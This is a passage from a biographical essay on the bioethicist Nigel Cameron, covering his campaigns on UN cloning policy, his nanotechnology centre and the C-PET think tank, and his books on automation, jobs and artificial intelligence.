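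In the same column, he explained how he hoped to persuade non-Christians. He believed the Enlightenment had translated Christian values into the public language of rights and dignity, so Christians could use that language with a clear conscience and work with anyone who shared it. A month earlier, in *A Common Cause for Our Common Humanity* (2005), he had described one such collaboration, a newspaper article he wrote with the pro-choice feminist Tina Stevens about Hwang Woo Suk, the South Korean cloning scientist who had covered up that some of the eggs he used were bought and others came from junior researchers.

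Concern about taking eggs from women held the alliance together. In an article for the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2005), Cameron cited an estimate that a single cloned embryo might take 100 eggs, and concluded that personal treatments for everyone would need "hundreds of millions of women". That assumes the technique would never improve and that doctors would offer it on an enormous scale. The worry about women selling their eggs was reasonable even at far smaller numbers, but it had little to do with what an embryo is. Cameron acknowledged that his new allies might not mind research on spare embryos, which he had gone to the Senate to oppose.

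### The United Nations and cloning

According to contributor notes at CBHD and BioCentre, Cameron represented the United States on delegations to the UN General Assembly and to UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. Sources give a date and a specific role only for the General Assembly delegation. The Center for Bioethics and Culture, which he chaired, says he was bioethics adviser to the American delegation at the UN's 2002 cloning talks, which eventually produced the 2005 declaration on cloning.

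In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce babies, according to *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* by the UN lawyer Arsanjani (2017). Costa Rica, the United States and more than 50 other countries wanted the treaty to ban cloning for research too, according to The New Atlantis. Belgium led a rival group that wanted to leave research cloning out of the ban.

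The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning* reported the American argument that a partial ban would in effect require governments to ensure that every cloned embryo died. Robert George, a Princeton philosopher who also advised the US mission, compared the dispute to a game of chicken. One side wanted to ban cloned babies immediately, since everyone agreed on that, while the other would rather risk a few cloned babies than permit an industry that destroyed embryos.

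In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, according to the UN's history of the *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Cameron was cheerful about it in *Banning Cloning Around the World*, a comment he wrote a few days later. He reasoned that people who move to postpone a vote usually expect to lose it, and he counted 64 countries sponsoring the full ban and 40 more supporting it.

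His count was too high. The Assembly shortened the delay, but in November 2004 its legal committee abandoned the treaty in favor of a nonbinding declaration. The committee approved the text on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent. The declaration received 20 fewer votes than Cameron had expected for a treaty.

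The declaration asks states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. It also asks them to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, and to prevent the exploitation of women, as Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* reports. "Inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that". Cameron told his *Christianity Today* readers that the declaration called on all nations to ban cloning for any purpose, which fits the first meaning. A government that sees nothing undignified in research cloning can take the second meaning and continue to allow it.

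He also played down the difference between a declaration and a treaty, pointing out that no country has to sign a treaty and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is only a declaration. Both points are true, but a country that signs a treaty has to change its laws. The Universal Declaration also had nearly every government's approval, while fewer than half of the UN's members backed the cloning declaration.

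In 2008 the United States used the declaration in a way that few people can have expected, to argue against a binding ban on reproductive cloning, the one kind that almost everyone wanted to stop. Advisers to UNESCO had suggested a treaty banning reproductive cloning alone. The United States objected that the Assembly had already condemned all cloning and that a narrower ban would imply something less, according to an American cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). By then Cameron had written a law review article on the subject with Anna Henderson, *Brave New World at the General Assembly* (2007).

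### UNESCO's declaration on bioethics

UNESCO adopted its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation on 19 October 2005. The UN News Centre's *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) highlights informed consent, confidentiality and access to good health care among the declaration's principles. States may write laws to suit their own traditions.

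The declaration never bans embryo research, but the phrase "ensuring respect for the life of human beings", in its aim to protect human rights, made people suspicious. According to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), the American delegation added the phrase during the final negotiations in June, although several countries had opposed it earlier. Dickson (2005), in *Sparks fly over UNESCO bioethics pact*, wrote that both supporters and critics saw the declaration as a way to persuade developing countries to outlaw research on embryos. The Americans also replaced "shall" with softer wording throughout, which would have weakened the declaration as a tool against such research.

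Cameron's part in this is unclear. Neither CBHD nor BioCentre says which UNESCO delegation he joined or when, and the cable on the June talks does not mention him. He thought the declaration "naturally fudges some issues", but he liked its statement that cultural differences cannot override basic human rights.

Cameron served on the US National Commission for UNESCO, which advises the State Department. According to CBHD's note of August 2017, he was then in his fourth term as a commissioner and chaired the commission's committee on social and human sciences.

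### The right to health

Cameron's largest claim from these years is that the US government nominated him as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to health. *Introduction to work of special rapporteur* describes the role as that of an independent expert who gathers information from governments and other organisations, reports on the right to health around the world, and recommends ways to protect it. CBHD dates the nomination to 2007 and BioCentre to 2008, though both dates could belong to one selection process. Cameron worked with both organisations, so neither is an independent source.

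It was a slightly odd post for an American nominee. The June 2005 cable had described keeping a "right to health" out of UNESCO's bioethical principles as a success, and in late 2008 American diplomats were still telling UNESCO that rights language was the wrong way to approach health care.

In June 2008 the Human Rights Council chose Anand Grover as Special Rapporteur on Health. He was an Indian lawyer who ran the HIV/AIDS unit of the Lawyers' Collective, a legal organisation. According to *Anand Grover appointed the Special Rapporteur on Health* (Collet, 2008), his candidacy came out of a search for experts from the global South that two Brazilian organisations held that March. The council's president proposed him on the advice of a consultative group. The United States was only an observer at the council and had no vote, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that June.

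Several delegations complained about the appointments that day. South Korea said the president had replaced the best-qualified candidate for the post on human trafficking, and Portugal wanted a more transparent list. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 13 Resolutions, Appoints 13 New Mandate Holders* records these complaints but no objection to Cameron, and it gives no reason for preferring Grover to him.

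## C-PET, automation and artificial intelligence

While campaigning against cloning, Cameron also started a centre on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules and atoms. Manufacturers were already using nanotechnology in sunscreens, car bumpers and stain-free clothes. The Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT), Chicago-Kent's parent university, announced the Center on Nanotechnology and Society on 28 September 2005, with Cameron as director. A grant of nearly $500,000 from Congress helped pay for it, according to IIT's *Center on Nanotechnology and Society Created at IIT* (2005).

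The centre grew out of the biotechnology institute that Cameron had started with the law professor Lori Andrews, and he brought the same worry to it. While his colleague Vivian Weil asked whether the particles in sunscreen pass through the skin, Cameron asked what would become of people who could redesign their own bodies and brains. He told IIT Magazine that technologies "give some people power over other people", with nature as the instrument. C. S. Lewis had written almost exactly this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), using the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as his examples. Because the argument didn't depend on a particular technology, Cameron could apply it to cloning and later to nanotechnology without changing it.

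The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, expected him to oppose the technology's more radical uses, especially in the human body, though its *Nanoethics heats up* added, "But perhaps he will surprise us!" Views at the centre's first public forum, that October, were fairly mixed. Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth wanted a moratorium on commercial nanoproducts until someone had evaluated their effects on health and the environment. A local nanotechnology executive called the field the next extension of technical progress, and the lawyer Joan Lebow pointed out that the people working with nanomaterials were in effect the first human subjects.

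*Nanoscale* (Cameron and Mitchell, 2007), a collection on policy, law, medicine and society, also includes both enthusiasts and critics. Cameron wrote one chapter, *The NELSI Landscape* (Mekel and Cameron, 2007), with Michele Mekel. It starts from a Neal Stephenson novel in which people solved the technical problems of nanotechnology long ago but still struggle with the ethical and legal ones.

In the 2005 announcement, Cameron said the centre "may be the first of its kind". He had dropped the "may be" by the time he spoke to the university's magazine, and later contributor notes, such as Genesis Systems' *Dr. Nigel Cameron*, repeat the firmer claim. The centre may have been the first at an American university devoted by name to nanotechnology and society, but Cameron was not the first to organise academic work on the subject. *University of South Carolina Gets Nanoscience* reports that the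 University of South Carolina already had a four-year, $1.3 million grant to study the field's societal and ethical implications. About a week after Cameron's announcement, UC Santa Barbara presented its own centre on nanotechnology and society, one of two that the National Science Foundation was funding as part of a national network. The other was at Arizona State University, and both universities must have been planning for some time.

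### The Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies

Cameron founded C-PET in Washington in 2007. The fullest statement of its aims is in a press release from Constellation Research (2011), a technology advisory firm whose board of advisers he had joined. C-PET complained that Washington neglected long-term questions about technology and that most think tanks began from a party line or a fixed position. It proposed to look about ten years ahead and identify the big questions, with help from people who disagreed about the answers.

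The release also calls C-PET "Washington's first nonpartisan think tank" on the long-term policy effects of emerging technologies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another nonpartisan technology policy organization in Washington, dates from 2006. C-PET can therefore be first only if "long-term" and "emerging" are read narrowly enough to exclude the Foundation's work.

Most of C-PET's known activity was organising discussions. In autumn 2008 it held an election forum at the National Press Club on space, biotechnology, nanotechnology and federal research. C-PET's *Election Roundtable Series* advertises a cheaper format for the 2012 election, in which anyone in the country could join experts by telephone. Cameron (2013), in *Shaping the Industrial Internet, aka Internet of Things*, invited people to an afternoon on networked machines and devices. The guests in July 2016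 were the head of TechNet, a political network of technology executives, and an innovation adviser to the president of the European Commission, according to Cameron (2016) in *Two invitations*.

In *May 28 invitation*, Cameron (2015) asked what the government's role was in "encouraging and enabling innovation", the subject of a roundtable on 28 May 2015. This wording assumes that innovation deserves encouragement, whereas for the 2012 series C-PET had asked whether federal policy had any role in innovation at all. The speakers were an analyst from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a former World Bank strategist, a former Intel lobbyist, and a cybersecurity consultant who had worked for the CIA's technology investment company. None of them was there to represent people whom innovation might harm.

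C-PET invited the unions to a meeting on automation and jobs before the autumn of 2016. The other participants included a leading government economist and Marshall Brain, an entrepreneur who warned that intelligent machines would amount to a second intelligent species. Cameron is the only source for what happened. When he asked a contact at the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, who was working on the problem there, the man said no one was. At the meeting Cameron tried to provoke the union representative by asking what would happen if self-driving trucks left the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, with "precisely no members" in ten or fifteen years. The representative did not seem very concerned.

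Cameron suspected that even union leaders were afraid of being called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They may simply have disagreed with him. By May 2018 the AFL-CIO was hosting its own event on the future of work (Route Fifty, 2018). One speaker, Economic Policy Institute vice president John Schmitt, expected technology to displace workers from some jobs, perhaps many, but saw no reason to think it would eliminate work overall.

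C-PET ran on very little money. Siviq's *Center for Policy on Emerging*, a summary of C-PET's tax returns, shows gifts of $78,354 in 2013 and $74,129 in 2014. Gifts fell to $5,739 in 2015 and never recovered. Cameron took no pay in 2017, and that year's return lists a loan from him, originally $29,556, for operating capital.

Cameron was still president in 2017, when he interviewed the neuroscientist James Giordano to welcome him as a senior fellow (Georgetown University, *Neuroscience, its Applications and Implications, Dr. Nigel Cameron Interviews Dr. James Giordano*, 2017). Intellispect's summary of the 2018 return lists Giordano as president and no longer lists Cameron. C-PET took in $1,195 that year and ended it with no assets. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists no later accounts and marks the organisation "Terminated". MNG Bookshop's page for Cameron's Koop biography still describes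 Cameron as C-PET's president and chief executive, which appears to be out of date.

The tax data do not show who the donors were or why they stopped giving. The invitations list the speakers and topics but not any conclusions, so there is little evidence on whether C-PET influenced policy. Its clearest legacy is probably Cameron's book on automation, which he says his colleagues there helped him sharpen.

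### The argument of *Will Robots Take Your Job?*

Cameron worked on *Will Robots Take Your Job?* while he held a visiting Fulbright chair at the University of Ottawa, in science and society. He dates the post to 2015–16, while CBHD dates it to 2016. Polity Press published the book in 2017. It begins with John Maynard Keynes's definition of technological unemployment as job losses that come faster than new uses for labour can be found.

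Cameron started from the claim, which many economists would accept, that even if new jobs eventually replace all the old ones, the people who lose the old ones may have a very hard time. He had in mind places like Detroit, Clydeside and South Wales, where the main industries shrank and many workers never found jobs as good. He expected the same to happen across the economy, in both skilled and unskilled occupations, as machines took over work ranging from driving to paralegal research.

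Cameron's more controversial claim is that enough new jobs may never come. Machines have usually made workers more productive, so employers still needed them, but a self-driving truck does the driver's whole job. Cameron takes this distinction from Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, who was once sure that automation could not cause lasting unemployment and later became less certain. Cameron also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave. Wiener argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms, and he expected the result to be worse than the unemployment of the 1930s.

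Cameron calls this outcome a "non-trivial" risk but does not predict it. In *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (2019), an article on the website of the Christian campaigning body CARE, he wrote, "Let's say there's a 25% chance they are right", referring to the economists and others who feared an end to full employment. He did not calculate the figure, and his argument does not need it to be exact, because if the loss would be enormous and permanent, even a modest chance of it justifies preparing. He later compared this to buying fire insurance for a house that will almost certainly never burn down.

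The reasoning is sound up to a point, but a homeowner knows what the insurance costs and what it will pay. If preparing means research, retraining plans and public discussion, it is cheap, and Cameron is clearly right that governments should do it. If it means slowing automation or rebuilding the tax system, it could be very expensive, and then whether the chance is 25% or 2% matters a great deal.

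Cameron opens the book with a passage by the conservative writer Charles Murray, who cites one study putting 9% of American jobs at risk from automation and another putting 47% at risk. The higher figure comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who judged whole occupations and, as LSE notes, were writing about the "next decade or two". The lower figure, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is based on the tasks people do within their jobs, and many jobs that look easy to automate include some tasks that are not. Both studies estimate what machines could do, not how many people will be out of work.

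Cameron was less careful about this in the CARE article, where he wrote that "report after report" had suggested that between a third and a half of present jobs in developed economies would be lost within 15 to 25 years. He treated jobs at risk as jobs lost and left out the 9% estimate printed at the front of his own book.

### The economists' objection

The usual reply is that people have feared machines for two centuries and employment has kept growing. Machines raise output, which raises incomes, and people spend the extra income on things that other people are paid to make. The index of *Will Robots Take Your Job?*, as reproduced on the e-book service Perlego, lists two economists who have studied this pattern, David Autor and James Bessen. Bessen's best-known example is the cash machine. American banks kept adding tellers for years after cash machines spread, because branches became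 cheaper to run and the banks opened more of them.

In *Are the Robots coming for our jobs?*, Cameron (2021) answers with the history of the Industrial Revolution. He cites a Bank of England economist's figure that unskilled workers rose from 20% to 40% of the British labour force between 1700 and 1850, as factories broke up the work of skilled weavers into simpler jobs that children could do. He also cites research finding that output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%. Because working hours rose by 20%, hourly pay fell by about 5%. Even David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, came to think that machinery often harmed workers.

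This is a good answer to anyone who promises a smooth transition, but it is much weaker support for the claim that work might run out. The people Cameron describes had work, though it was badly paid and the hours were longer than before. To show that full employment could end for good, he has to rely on the argument that the new machines replace workers entirely, which the history of earlier machines cannot prove or disprove.

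He supports it with a comparison between Kodak, which once employed 145,000 people, and Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The contrast is striking but not quite fair, because it leaves out the large numbers of people who make and run the phones, mobile networks and data centres that Instagram's users needed.

Reviewers liked the book's modesty. The Shepherd Express reviewer found it refreshing that Cameron "doesn't pretend to be a seer", and also accused the World Bank of offering platitudes. Cameron is kinder to the Bank in his preface, where he recalls that when he spoke to economists there, none of them told him that all would be well. The historian Michael Burleigh (2017) called the book fascinating and asked whether historical comparisons might be irrelevant to a change this complete, but neither he nor the Shepherd Express reviewer tested the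 book's economic claims. Burleigh was writing for UnHerd, the British website where Cameron was the first technology editor, so his praise is not fully independent.

*Automation* (2017), a review article from the London School of Economics on the claim that automation is "different this time", makes a different criticism. It faults Silicon Valley for treating the future as something that technology brings about by itself, and argues that public bodies should help decide it. Cameron would have agreed with much of this, since he wanted political leaders to stop avoiding the subject. But his comparison with fire insurance treats mass unemployment as an accident, although employers and governments will partly decide how far it goes.

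### The forecasts in 2026

At least ten years have passed since Cameron asked about the Teamsters, and the union still has members. The company Aurora began driverless commercial freight runs in Texas in 2025, so he was right to take the technology seriously, but people still drive most American trucks. His longer limit of fifteen years has not passed. He offered the example to provoke a union official, so it would be unfair to treat it as a prediction.

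It is also too early to judge the broader estimate in his CARE article that a third to a half of existing jobs, including those of bank clerks and paralegals, would be lost within 15 to 25 years. He wrote the article in 2017, so that period ends in about 2032 at the earliest. Even then, counting the lost jobs will not answer his larger question of whether enough new ones have replaced them.

### Superhuman AI and autonomous weapons

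Cameron had been speaking about more extreme risks since at least 2008, when Congressman Brad Sherman invited him to testify before a House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. Sherman wanted to explore whether governments should control some new technologies, especially those that would "enhance" human beings, as they control nuclear technology. In *Are we 'summoning the demon'?*, Cameron recalls quoting an essay by Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that technology would either destroy humanity or tempt people to re-engineer themselves into machines. Cameron added that the subject was too important to leave to ethicists.

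In that article, written for CARE in 2019, Cameron considers the possibility that computers will suddenly become far more intelligent than people, which he says might happen soon, in many years or never. Since nobody can rule it out, he thinks everyone should take it seriously. He reasons about jobs in the same way, and the same difficulty applies. There are many disasters that nobody can rule out, so he needs some reason to think this one is likely enough to deserve attention ahead of the others. He mostly points to people who were worried, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Their concern is some evidence, but he does not explain how a machine might escape human control or what would stop it.

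He asks whether machines should decide to kill without human supervision, and leaves the question open. He is more definite about politics. The government panel at a United Nations summit on AI that May had consisted of representatives from Tunisia, Zimbabwe and the Bahamas. Cameron said he would believe governments were serious when senior people from the United States, China and the European Union sat on it.

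### Robots, work and Christian readers

In 2017 CARE published Cameron's second book on the subject, this one for churches. *The Robots Are Coming: Us, Them, and God* has seventeen short chapters with questions for group study. In an extract in *My neighbour, the Robot* (Cameron, 2018), he writes that the world will soon be full of new creatures which "won't be people" or animals, but will not be "things" in the old sense either. He writes that God gave human beings dominion over the rest of creation, and that they have used it to make machines that will become more and more like them.

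Calling robots a new species gets a reader's attention, but it fits awkwardly with Cameron's earlier work. In 2001 he argued before the Senate that embryos deserve protection because they belong to the human species. By that standard, a robot that becomes more like a person has no stronger claim to protection, and a Christian reader might want to know why the resemblance matters at all. Steve Carter, a retired pastor, noticed a similar gap in his review of the book, *The Robots are Coming* (Foundations, 2018). He thought it excellent on the technology but "brief on the biblical assessment of God's image in man".

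The 2021 chapter has more theology, most of it about work. In Genesis, Adam looks after the garden before the fall, so work is good in itself and becomes toil only afterwards. Cameron asks what happens to a Christian's sense of calling if there is no paid work. He suggests that churches prepare for far more volunteers and develop a "theology of retirement", since many people already live for years without a job. He observes that people who retire happily tend to create something very like another job for themselves.

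Cameron is "no fan" of a universal income, in which the state pays everyone whether or not they work, and he thinks the attention it gets distracts from the loss of routine, colleagues and self-respect. Those losses are real, and a monthly payment would not make up for them. But his main example of a successful second career is Bill Gates, and the others include wealthy people who sit on the boards of orchestras and museums. They could afford to work for nothing. A truck driver who has lost their job needs an income before volunteering can help much, and the chapter offers no alternative to a universal income for providing it.

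Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, praised the chapter as an excellent introduction. However, Croft (2021), in *The Robot Will See You Now*, was surprised that it did not say more about the gig economy and "what happens when humans work for machines". Cameron does discuss Uber and Amazon, but mainly as companies that destroyed older jobs and would soon automate their own. Croft was asking about the people who already had those jobs and whose work was directed by software.
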